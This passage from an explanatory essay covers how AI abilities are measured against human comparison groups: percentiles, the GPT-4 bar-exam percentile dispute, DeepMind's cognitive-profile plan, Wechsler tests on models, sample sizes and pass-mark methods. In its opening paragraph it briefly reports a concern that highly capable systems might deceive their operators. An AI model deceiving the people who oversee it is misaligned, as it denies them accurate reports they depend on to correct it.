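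Their placement of risks at different levels is useful mainly because it separates questions that a single AGI threshold would combine. They expected the risks at levels 1 and 2 to come mostly from people misusing AI, and at levels 4 and 5 they worried that a system able to outperform its operators might deceive them. They were less convincing in linking job losses to level 3. A system at the 50th percentile already does the task as well as half of the people who have the skill, and an employer who could get that work more cheaply might not wait for a system at the 90th percentile.

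### Whether a definition should exclude most people

Some critics argue that a definition of AGI can't be right if most humans would fail it, because humans are the standard example of general intelligence. They mainly object to requiring that AI be able to do anything that any human can do at a computer. To meet this standard, an AI would have to match Einstein at physics and the best person in every other field, which no human has ever done. The critics also fear that people who keep saying "not AGI yet" on these grounds will overlook how fast AI is improving.

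Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and separates generality from level of ability. He told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Early language models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did many of them badly, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. If generality is all that matters, an evaluator needs a wide range of tasks but doesn't need a pass mark based on human performance.

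People who prefer a demanding definition reply that most of what makes AGI worth arguing about, from scientific discovery to catastrophic risk, depends on abilities that most people lack. A system with ordinary abilities might qualify as AGI but have few of the consequences that readers expect of AGI. Defenders of the modest definition answer that "superintelligence" is already the term for systems with those consequences.

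The objection is a good reason not to use experts as the standard for a claim of human-level generality, but a weak one for excluding them from a risk threshold. A developer setting a risk threshold wants to know when a system becomes dangerous, not to define intelligence, and so has no reason to choose a threshold that most people would pass.

One problem with a definition that includes most humans is that untrained people lack many skills they could easily learn. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play passably within weeks, so it would be strange to say that a system that can't play at all has matched them. One proposal from online debate is to compare AI with the median person after a month's training in each task that people do at a computer. The comparison would then depend far more on what ordinary people can learn than on what they have already studied.

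A month is enough to learn the rules of chess or a new spreadsheet program, but it is far too short for tax law. A reply to the proposal suggested giving people whatever training suits the task, and giving the AI system the same training if it needs any. For tax law that would take years, so the standard would move towards that of people who practise the skill. The two standards would probably still differ, because practising lawyers chose the subject and passed its exams, while a random sample of adults with the same teaching would include many with no talent for it. The larger obstacle is practical, because an evaluator would have to train a representative sample of adults in every task on the test to find out how well the median person does after a month.

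### The arithmetic of changing groups

An evaluator can estimate how much the choice of group matters before testing anyone. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that a group, perhaps people with a degree, averages 0.7 SD above the adult population. The group's median member would then score at about the 76th percentile of the population. An evaluator could report a system that matches this person as average for the group or as better than about three quarters of adults.

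To convert any other result, the evaluator subtracts 0.7 from the number of standard deviations the result lies above the population average, then looks up the new percentile. The table uses the same method, which assumes that scores are as widely spread within the group as in the population.

| Percentile among all adults | Distance from the population average | Percentile within the group |
|---|---|---|
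| 50th | 0 | 24th |
| 76th | +0.7 SD | 50th |
| 90th | +1.28 SD | 72nd |
| 98th | +1.98 SD | 90th |

The change is largest near the middle, where most people are. Selected groups also tend to vary less than the population, so the evaluator should divide the distance from the group's mean by the group's SD. If that SD were 0.8 of the population's, the median adult would be at the 19th percentile of the group instead of the 24th, and a system at the 90th percentile of adults would be at the 77th instead of the 72nd.

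A gap of 0.7 SD is large but possible. If American universities gave degrees to exactly the 37% of adults with the highest scores on some test, graduates would average about 1 SD above the population. The real gap must be smaller, because many people who would do well on the test don't have degrees. The gap can be far larger for experts in a skill that takes years to learn, and then nearly everyone in the population scores below the weakest expert.

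### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The model is long out of date, but the dispute about its percentile still shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter, because the group changed while the score stayed the same.

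GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 for multiple-choice questions and 140 for essays. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that OpenAI had given no source for the percentile it reported for this score. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish charts for its own, similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

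Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
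| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On the whole exam, GPT-4 outscored about 62 of every 100 first-time test-takers. Martínez estimates that 31 of the 100 scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. The abstract of Martínez's paper gives the 48th percentile, but the paper's own conversion table lists that percentile for a score of 300.

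The estimates for first-time test-takers and for people who passed are less certain than they look, because Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated the spread for the whole exam from New York pass rates. The 15th percentile for essays is especially rough. It treats everyone with a low essay score as having failed, but some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores, so GPT-4 probably ranked somewhat higher on essays among people who passed. Still, removing people who failed can only lower the rank of a system that passed.

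Martínez said that the most accurate comparison is with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the percentile should show how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. This seems right, although practising lawyers, unlike people who have just passed, may have forgotten much of what the exam covers. Candidates also gain nothing professionally by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on a competitive entrance test. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected the 68th-percentile estimate. Their paper had focused on the average test-taker's score, and an early draft mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote.

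GPT-4's score was uncertain too. The researchers who graded the essays had legal training, but they didn't report using an official marking scheme or being trained as bar examiners. If they were 9 points too generous, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July test-takers. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the answers right, against 75.7% in the original. But that score depended on the prompt. A bare request to answer the question put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed, and a prompt with worked examples raised that to the 82nd. An evaluator who reports a percentile therefore has to describe the test conditions as well as the comparison group.

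None of this changes the finding that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, regardless of how other candidates did.

### The claims of September 2026

The statements made about GPT-6 Astra at its launch were even less specific than OpenAI's percentile. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". By then, the term no longer had the consequences it once had under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

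In an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, Brockman suggested that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. That threshold is based on what most people would call AGI rather than on what they can do. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived a few days after the launch. It was his second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. An agent's popularity doesn't measure how its abilities compare with people's.

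Since neither man named a test or a threshold, their statements could refer to any of the five groups, each of which would need different evidence. If they meant ordinary adults, Astra's lead over the median human tester on ARC-AGI-3 supports the claim for unfamiliar puzzles. The organisation behind the benchmark warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and AGI Society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. If they meant well-educated adults as Hendrycks and colleagues define them, the claim would require results in all ten of the domains in that definition, including long-term memory.

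OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on another called AutomationBench. These scores are not percentiles, so they don't show how Astra ranks against people. To use them to predict effects on jobs, a forecaster would need to know how people who do such work for a living perform on the same tasks, since an office worker might complete 30% of them or 90%.

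How Astra compares with experts varies by field. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours, which is strong evidence that it can compete with experts in mathematics. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel was comparing it with a single expert, himself. Most adults couldn't do his work at any speed, so compared with them, the same performance would be evidence of remarkable ability.

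## Scoring against a distribution of people

After choosing a comparison group, an evaluator must test some of its members, turn their results into a table of percentiles and look up the AI system's result in the table. Publishers of intelligence tests have scored people this way for decades. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed doing the same for AI across the whole of human cognition.

In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. For each faculty, the evaluator gives the same range of tasks to the system and to a large sample of people, then calculates the percentage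 of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

So far this is a plan. The paper contains no human data, and its example profiles describe three imaginary systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they thought existing tests were weakest. The results were due on 1 June. DeepMind does not appear to have published any human norms for the framework since then.

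### Finding the people

Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They don't name a country, so an evaluator would first have to decide whose demographics the sample should match. Language and culture make this decision harder than it looks. If the evaluator chooses adults in one country who finished secondary school, the best method is to draw names at random from a register, so that everyone in the group has a known chance of selection. A cheaper method is to recruit volunteers online and then weight their results to match the group's demographics.

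Suppose 600 of 1,000 volunteers have degrees, but only 40% of the target population does. The evaluator counts each graduate as 40/60, or 0.67 of a person, and each non-graduate as 60/40, or 1.5 people. If a system outperforms 55% of the graduates and 85% of the non-graduates, it is at the 67th percentile of the volunteers before weighting and the 73rd after. Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends more heavily on the 400 non-graduates. The weighted sample is about as informative as a random sample of 857 people.

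Weights can correct only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. People who sign up for paid online tests may be more patient or more used to puzzles than neighbours of the same age, sex and schooling. Weighting also cannot represent people who never sign up.

Some recent human baselines were not meant to represent a population. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive abilities in language models, tested 36 people: twelve high-school students, twelve doctoral students and twelve IT engineers with degrees. These groups are useful for comparing levels of education, but together they don't represent adults in general. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through the online platform Prolific, from a pool with experience of evaluating AI models, and excluded people in Italy and Germany because some links didn't work there. The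 sample is a decent size, but its members are probably better than most adults at checking facts.

The ARC puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, show why the purpose of a human study matters. The organisers wanted to establish that people could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, without training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they could. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an average of about nine or ten people attempted each task, and the organisers kept a task if two people solved it within two attempts. The participants were not a random sample. A task that only two out of ten people solved would still count as solvable by humans, but a system that failed it would have done no worse than most of the people who tried.

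The same post cites a separate study of 1,729 crowd workers on an earlier set of ARC tasks. Together, the workers solved 99% of the public evaluation tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one worker solved it. The average worker solved only 64%. A system that scored 80% would be well above the average worker but well below the workers' combined score. Only the comparison with the average worker helps place the system in a distribution of people.

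### Giving people and systems the same test

Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. Deciding which tools to allow is the hardest part. An evaluator learns little about a system's memory for historical events if the system can search the internet. But companies increasingly sell models together with search and other tools, and Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole product, since the model alone would behave differently from what people use. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools as the system.

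Evaluators have made very different choices about which tools people may use. The *AwarenessBench* participants could use pen and paper, a calculator and an electronic dictionary, but no search engine or chatbot. The researchers told them to expect up to five hours of testing and recommended regular breaks. In the Prolific study, participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, and they spent about three minutes on each question. An evaluator could call either group's average "human performance", but the first average is closer to what people know and can work out, while the second partly measures how well they use the AI tools of early 2026.

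Motivation affects people's scores too. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers asked 517 people on Prolific to explore small simulated worlds and then answer questions about how they worked. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, but scores still varied widely, and they attributed much of the variation to effort. They therefore used the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem as their human baseline, which they describe as representing an average but engaged person.

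Using the 80th percentile is a sensible response to careless answers, but it probably sets the bar too high. Some people who tried hard will also have done badly, and using the 80th percentile discounts their results as if they came from a lack of effort. The baseline also takes the 80th percentile separately on each problem. Different people do well on different problems, so hardly anyone would reach that level on all of them, and someone who did would rank above the 80th percentile on the whole test. Paying people partly by results would be a more direct way to get them to try.

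A human average alone shows none of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, covers most of it. Developers should state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the AI system's. They should also briefly justify summarising human results with anything other than an average, such as the 80th percentile.

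### From raw scores to a cognitive profile

Once people have taken the test, the evaluator lists every possible raw score with the weighted percentage of people who scored below it. The system's percentile is the entry next to its own score. Without such a table, even a detailed result can be hard to interpret. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 worked out all six rules on the easy version of a card-sorting test and placed 83% of the cards correctly. That is about 11 errors if there were 64 cards and about 21 if there were 128. Hendrycks and colleagues use a cut-off of fewer than 15 errors for adaptation, which GPT-5 would meet only with the 64-card count. The evaluator would need adults to sort the same cards to find out how an ordinary adult would rank.

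A separate table for each task isn't enough for a profile by faculty, because each person also needs an overall score for memory, another for reasoning and so on. The same people should therefore take all the tasks in a faculty, and the evaluator could then average each person's results. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from the difficulty of the questions a test-taker gets right. This method needs more data, but it can combine results from people who answered different questions.

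Testing people on this scale would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. At the £15 an hour that the Prolific study paid, testing 1,000 people for five hours each would cost £75,000 in wages. Testing each person in ten five-hour sessions, one per faculty, would cost £750,000. Recruiting a random sample would cost more.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles across ten faculties. A system below the median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on all of them. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about such a system, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

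Most people would fail a standard that required them to score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. But people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, about one person in eleven would pass, and the other ten would have "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system that passes outperforms at least half of the sample in each faculty, but its abilities are more even than those of most people in the sample.

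The median can still be a reasonable target for AI. Other people can make up for one person's weakness, but the same weakness in a widely used system would appear everywhere the system is used. However, a developer who says a system is "above the human median in everything" is describing a profile that few people have.

### How many people are enough

Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty and list three main sources: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended faculty, and randomness in a system's answers. The choice of people is a fourth source. Suppose a system outperforms 90 people in a random sample of 100. The standard error, which measures how much this percentage would typically vary between samples, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from the 84th percentile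 to the 96th. A method better suited to small samples gives the 83rd to the 94th. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.95 points.

The same uncertainty affects a pass mark. An evaluator who wants to set it at the 90th percentile has to estimate which score that is. On an IQ scale, it is about 119, and near that point, one percentile corresponds to roughly 0.85 IQ points.

| People tested | 95% interval for a system that beats 90% of them | 95% interval for the score at the 90th percentile |
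|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84th to 96th percentile | 114 to 124 |
| 1,000 | 88th to 92nd percentile | 118 to 121 |

With 100 people, a system that scored 117 could pass or fail depending on who took part, but with 1,000 it would nearly always fail. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. These figures assume a random sample. A thousand volunteers from one website would give an equally narrow interval, but it might miss the population's true value.

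Very small groups can support only rough statements. A system that was better than 78% of doctoral students would outscore all of twelve randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. Beating every member of a group as small as those in *AwarenessBench* is therefore weak evidence that a system is better than nearly all such students. Estimating high percentiles also requires many people, since a sample of 100 has only one person in its top 1%.

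### Wechsler tests for language models

Some tests already have good norms, so an evaluator can use them to score an AI system without testing any people. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) did this with the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, published in 2008. They turned its questions into written prompts and images and gave them to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted the scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

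The models in the table are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Verbal comprehension covers vocabulary, general knowledge and explaining what two things have in common. Perceptual reasoning consists of visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern or finding what is missing from a picture.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99th | above 99.9th | below 0.1st |
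| GPT-4o | 99.7th | above 99.9th | 0.3rd |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82nd | 99.5th | below 0.1st |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.7th | 99.9th | below 0.1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99th | above 99.9th | below 0.1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9th | 99.9th | 10th |

An average of these columns would not describe any of the models well. The researchers did not calculate a full IQ for the models either. They left out the processing-speed tests because they saw no way to give them to a model and keep the comparison with people valid. They also replaced a task that involves arranging physical blocks.

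The working-memory percentiles are the least convincing. In one test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it from memory, sometimes backwards. The models had the digits in their prompt and could copy them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full text gave models an advantage on some tests. Hendrycks and colleagues, who used different tasks such as following a long film, gave GPT-4 only 2 points out of 10 for working memory.

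Written prompts sometimes put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers kept phrases such as "Listen" from the original instructions, and some models replied that they could not hear. The researchers also had to choose an age group for the models, although none is a good fit for a machine. The test has separate norms for each age group because average performance changes with age, so the same answers would have earned different percentiles if the researchers had treated the models as 70-year-olds.

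### Why norms go out of date

The Wechsler norms were already 16 years old when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used them. Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The usual estimate is about 3 IQ points per decade, but the rate has varied between countries and abilities, and the rise has stalled or reversed in some places.

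If scores had kept rising at that rate, the average adult in 2024 would have scored 104.8 on the 2008 norms. A person who scored 100, the average on those norms, would have been at about the 37th percentile of adults that year. About 17% of adults would have reached a pass mark set at the 2008 90th percentile, instead of 10%. Even after ten years, a score at the 90th percentile would have slipped to about the 86th.

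When a population's scores change over time, an evaluator can keep the old pass mark or test a new sample to set a new one. Keeping the old mark makes results comparable across years, since systems from 2024 and 2030 must reach the same score, but the label "90th percentile" gradually becomes false. Testing a new sample keeps the label accurate, but a system could then fall from the 90th percentile to the 83rd without answering any question differently. The simplest solution is to report the raw score with the year of the norms.

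Ageing matters most for results in the middle of the distribution. The same correction would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal comprehension from the 99.9th percentile to about the 99.6th and its perceptual reasoning from the 10th to about the 6th, which wouldn't change conclusions about the model.

Norms for people who use AI tools will probably become outdated much faster. The participants in the Prolific study could consult the chatbots available at the time, so if chatbots improve, similar people will score higher a year later even if they have learned nothing.

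### Norms made from models

Norms can also come from AI systems. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) concluded from the Wechsler results that human tests were too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others to track their progress. They built a replacement, the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 questions in nine tests modelled mainly on Wechsler tests. The Wechsler test that uses strings of digits stops at nine, but the AIQ version continues to 1,600. They planned to compare each model's score with the scores of other models.

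The results covered six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and several from OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on all four working-memory tests, where 1.5 Flash had scored between 39% and 67%. In pattern completion, accuracy rose from 29%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, to 80%. On finding the missing part of a picture, it rose from 53% to 80%, so the newest model made fewer than half as many mistakes as the oldest. That gives little support to Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who call this ability "largely stagnant" and suspect a basic limit in how such models work.

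In practice, the researchers used a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the benchmark's norm. They found that the odds of a correct answer were about 52 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This works for measuring improvement, but without human results on the same questions, nobody can tell whether 80% on the missing-part test is better or worse than an ordinary adult's score. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also expect the tests to be too easy for the next generation of models and recommend setting new norms periodically.

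Burden anticipated this problem in 2024. There are few leading models and they change constantly, and Burden added that nobody knew whether training a similar model on similar data would reliably produce a similar system. A question's difficulty also changes over time if the evaluator measures it by how many models fail the question. One that most models fail in January may be easy for most of them by December.

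AI models may have too much in common to count as separate test-takers in a norm sample, even though there are now hundreds of them. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category, such as an occupation, and compared their answers with those American undergraduates gave in about 2004. On average, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. The models' answers were about as varied as if they had split evenly between 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students. A more diverse group of people would probably have differed even more. The study tested word choice rather than ability, so it doesn't prove that models make the same mistakes in reasoning, but it does suggest that 105 models may provide much less independent information than 105 people.

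A population of models is also easy to change. If a model outperforms 60 of 100 others and a company then releases 100 small, weak models, the first model will outperform 160 of 200 and rise from the 60th percentile to the 80th. Percentiles among models can still help a customer choose between the products on sale this month, but they can't serve as a lasting standard for general intelligence.

Human norms avoid these difficulties, because new models don't change how people perform. But a test still may not measure the same ability in machines as in people, as Burden objects about Raven's matrices. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Low percentiles can mislead in the same way for AI, as with the models that replied that they couldn't hear.

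The AIQ vocabulary test provides some direct evidence for this objection. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues made the questions harder by using rarer words, which works for people. Rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones, so a test meant to get steadily harder was almost uniformly easy for them. A person who can define "investiture" almost certainly knows thousands of more common words and has probably read a lot. The same correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

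The categories used to group human cognitive tasks may also not suit models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 human cognitive tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one memory task, the models, like people, fell for deliberately confusing items more often than for control items, but they also raised far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did. Grouping the tasks into the usual cognitive categories predicted the models' results no more reliably than random groupings of the same size.

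The leading models might behave differently, and groups are hard to detect with only 13 tasks. But if the result holds more widely, a system's percentile for attention in a DeepMind profile would depend heavily on which attention tasks the evaluator picked. An evaluator could check this by leaving out one task at a time and recalculating the percentile. If it jumped from the 40th to the 85th, it would be better to publish the results for each task than a single figure for attention.

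## Scoring against a fixed standard of mastery

An evaluator can decide in advance what a system must be able to do and score it against that standard, instead of ranking it against people. The result can be an estimate of how much of a domain the system has learned, or a decision about whether it has learned enough. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, a review of ways to choose pass marks in education, Shepard (1980) points out that only the decision requires a cut score. Most problems with fixed standards arise from the judgement needed to choose that score.

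### From a domain to a pass mark

To build a mastery test, the evaluator specifies a domain, describes what someone at each level can do, and collects tasks that match the descriptions. The evaluator then runs a trial to find faulty tasks, sets the cut score, and checks whether the test would classify the same person the same way twice.

Questions that fit the same narrow description can differ widely in difficulty. *Can criterion referencing work*, by the assessment company No More Marking, discusses the criterion "can compare two fractions to identify which is larger". An examiner could test this with 3/7 and 5/7, where a student only has to notice that 5 is more than 3, or with 5/7 and 8/11, where the student has to work out that the fractions equal 55/77 and 56/77. The pass rate will depend on which questions the examiner chooses, and No More Marking reports that examiners are bad at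 predicting how hard a question will be. After New Zealand adopted a strict system of this kind, pass rates fell dramatically from one year to the next.

Adding detail to a standard helps only up to a point. *What do I have to do to get the grade?* (Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2025) cites a requirement in England's national curriculum that pupils "use conventional punctuation". The requirement doesn't specify how many mistakes a pupil may make, or whether a pupil who never uses inverted commas but otherwise punctuates perfectly has met it. When the British government introduced GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16, it hoped to grade them against explicit criteria. In many subjects the list of criteria became unmanageable, and examiners still interpreted the criteria differently.

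The evaluator also needs a rule for combining results. A strict rule requires the test-taker to meet every criterion, so one slip can mean failure. Someone who meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time would meet all ten only about 60% of the time, if the slips are unrelated. A rule based on the total score is more lenient, but strength in one part of the domain can then hide a serious weakness in another.

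Consistency is worst near the cut score. The table uses the 40-question algebra test with a cut score of 32, and assumes that each version of the test is a random sample from a large domain.

| Share of the domain the test-taker can do | Chance of passing | Chance of the same result on two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 80% |
| 80% | 59% | 52% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% |

A test-taker exactly at the standard has about an even chance of passing. Shepard explains that a good test can separate people well above the standard from people well below it, but people just on either side are almost indistinguishable. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem with AI, because a system can take 50 versions of a test in fresh sessions without getting tired.

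### The Angoff method

In 1971 William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, described what became one of the standard ways to set a cut score. Each judge imagines a person who barely deserves to pass and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is that judge's cut score. A judge who gives the person an 80% chance on each of ten questions sets the cut score at 8.

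Suppose three judges want a cut score for "a barely well-educated adult" on a test with five questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the price after a 20% discount | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Put three historical events in order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Identify the conclusion of an editorial | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Explain why there are seasons | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
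| Find the derivative of x² | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Cut score** | **4.10** | **3.05** | **3.45** | **3.53** |

The panel's cut score is 3.53 out of 5, or about 71%. On a test of 100 questions with the same mix, the judges' individual pass marks would be 82, 61 and 69. Nearly half of the gap between Judges A and B comes from the calculus question. Judge A may have imagined someone with a science degree, and Judge B someone who gave up mathematics at 16 and went on to study literature. Both people fit the phrase "well-educated adult". Replacing A with another judge who agreed with B would lower the panel's pass mark from 71% to 64%.

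Shepard prefers this method to more elaborate ones because it doesn't hide how subjective the task is. Judges who feel that they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air" are less likely to mistake the result for a scientific finding. Discussion and training can bring their estimates closer together, but can't show that the judges have agreed on the right person.

### How far methods and judges disagree

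Some alternatives also rely on judgements about questions. In Leo Nedelsky's method, from 1954, judges look at each multiple-choice question, cross out the answers that a barely qualified person would recognise as wrong, and assume that the person guesses among the rest. If two answers remain, the chance of success is 50%, and if only the right one remains, it is 100%. No value between 50% and 100% is possible, which helps explain why the method usually produces lower pass marks than others. In Robert Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by relevance and difficulty, then decide how many in each group the person should get right.

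The choice of method for setting the pass mark can greatly change how many people fail. In a 1980 study of general surgery candidates that Shepard cites, 23% failed under the Nedelsky method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's method. Shepard rejects the defence that the results should differ because the methods define competence differently. Shepard's objection is that a school board or medical board that wants to know who is competent can't tell which definition it is getting.

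In the **contrasting-groups method**, teachers or other experts use evidence other than the test to name some people who have clearly mastered the subject and some who clearly haven't. Both groups take the test, and the cut score goes where it best separates them. If masters average 34 on the algebra test and non-masters average 26, and the groups are equally large and varied, the best cut score is 30. Stricter experts might move borderline people from the master group to the non-master group. Both averages would then rise, perhaps to 35 and 28, and the cut score would become 31.5.

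This method can also go badly wrong. Researchers used it to set a standard for a mathematics test taken by 11th-grade students in New Jersey, but the scores of the students whom teachers had judged "masters" and "non-masters" overlapped so much that everybody met the resulting pass mark. One possible reason is that the weakest students had already dropped out, so the "non-masters" would have seemed borderline in a younger class.

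The **bookmark method**, which dates from the 1990s, combines judgement with data on difficulty. Test developers give the questions to a large sample of people and arrange them from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a bookmark where a barely qualified person's chance of answering correctly falls below a chosen level, usually two in three. The cut score is the score of someone who has exactly that chance at the bookmark. Judges find this easier than estimating dozens of probabilities, but the cut score depends on the chosen level. If the developers changed the level from two in three to one in two and the bookmarks stayed in place, the cut score would fall.

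Panels of judges often arrive at similar averages, but this does not show that the individual judges agree. Two random samples of judges from the same profession will tend to have similar averages even if the individuals disagree strongly, and Shepard reports that studies found considerable differences within panels. The averages can also be wrong. One group of testing specialists complained that expert committees often set pass marks that would have failed more than half of the candidates. All of these candidates had completed accredited training and supervised field work, and the specialists believed that most were competent.

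Most of this evidence comes from the 1970s and 1980, and modern panels usually have better training and several rounds of discussion. But Shepard didn't expect better technique to solve the underlying problem that competence increases gradually and a pass mark has to divide it somewhere.

### Norms behind the standard

No More Marking reports that Angoff also had a more basic doubt about fixed standards, arguing that most criteria depend on norms. People decide how much is enough by thinking about how much others manage. Shepard makes the same point with Einstein, who wouldn't have counted as a genius if everyone could easily work out the theory of relativity. What examiners consider the minimum for a doctor likewise depends partly on what other doctors have been able to learn.

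California once had an exam that allowed 16-year-olds to leave high school early. Its pass mark was the 50th percentile of a representative sample of students about to graduate. Shepard imagines that judges had instead set the mark by reading the questions. People would have called a mark at the 75th percentile far too strict, since the exam was meant to release students who knew the essentials, and a mark at the 15th percentile too lenient. In both cases, they would have used a norm to decide whether the fixed standard was reasonable.

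Officials in Georgia set the pass mark on a test for teachers at the least a teacher could possibly know, then lowered it further to allow for measurement error. When too few teachers passed to fill the available jobs, they replaced the standard with one that produced about the right number of passes.

Angoff's argument affects the cut score but not the estimate of how much someone knows, and even a cut score derived from norms can stay fixed when the population changes. The foot was presumably based on the length of somebody's foot, but the unit doesn't change if people's feet get bigger. Angoff seems to have accepted this. In *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT*, Angoff (1974) compared the scale of the SAT, the American college admissions test, with the inch, because both must stay stable to mean anything in terms of people's experience. He saw no conflict in reading an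 SAT score both as a rank and as a level of performance. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, likewise argue that it is too early to declare criterion-referenced testing dead, and they value it for giving scores a substantive meaning in specific domains.

Some standards depend more on the consequences of failure than on what people usually achieve. If every pilot crashed one landing in twenty, a 95% success rate would be typical, but it would still be too dangerous to count as mastery.

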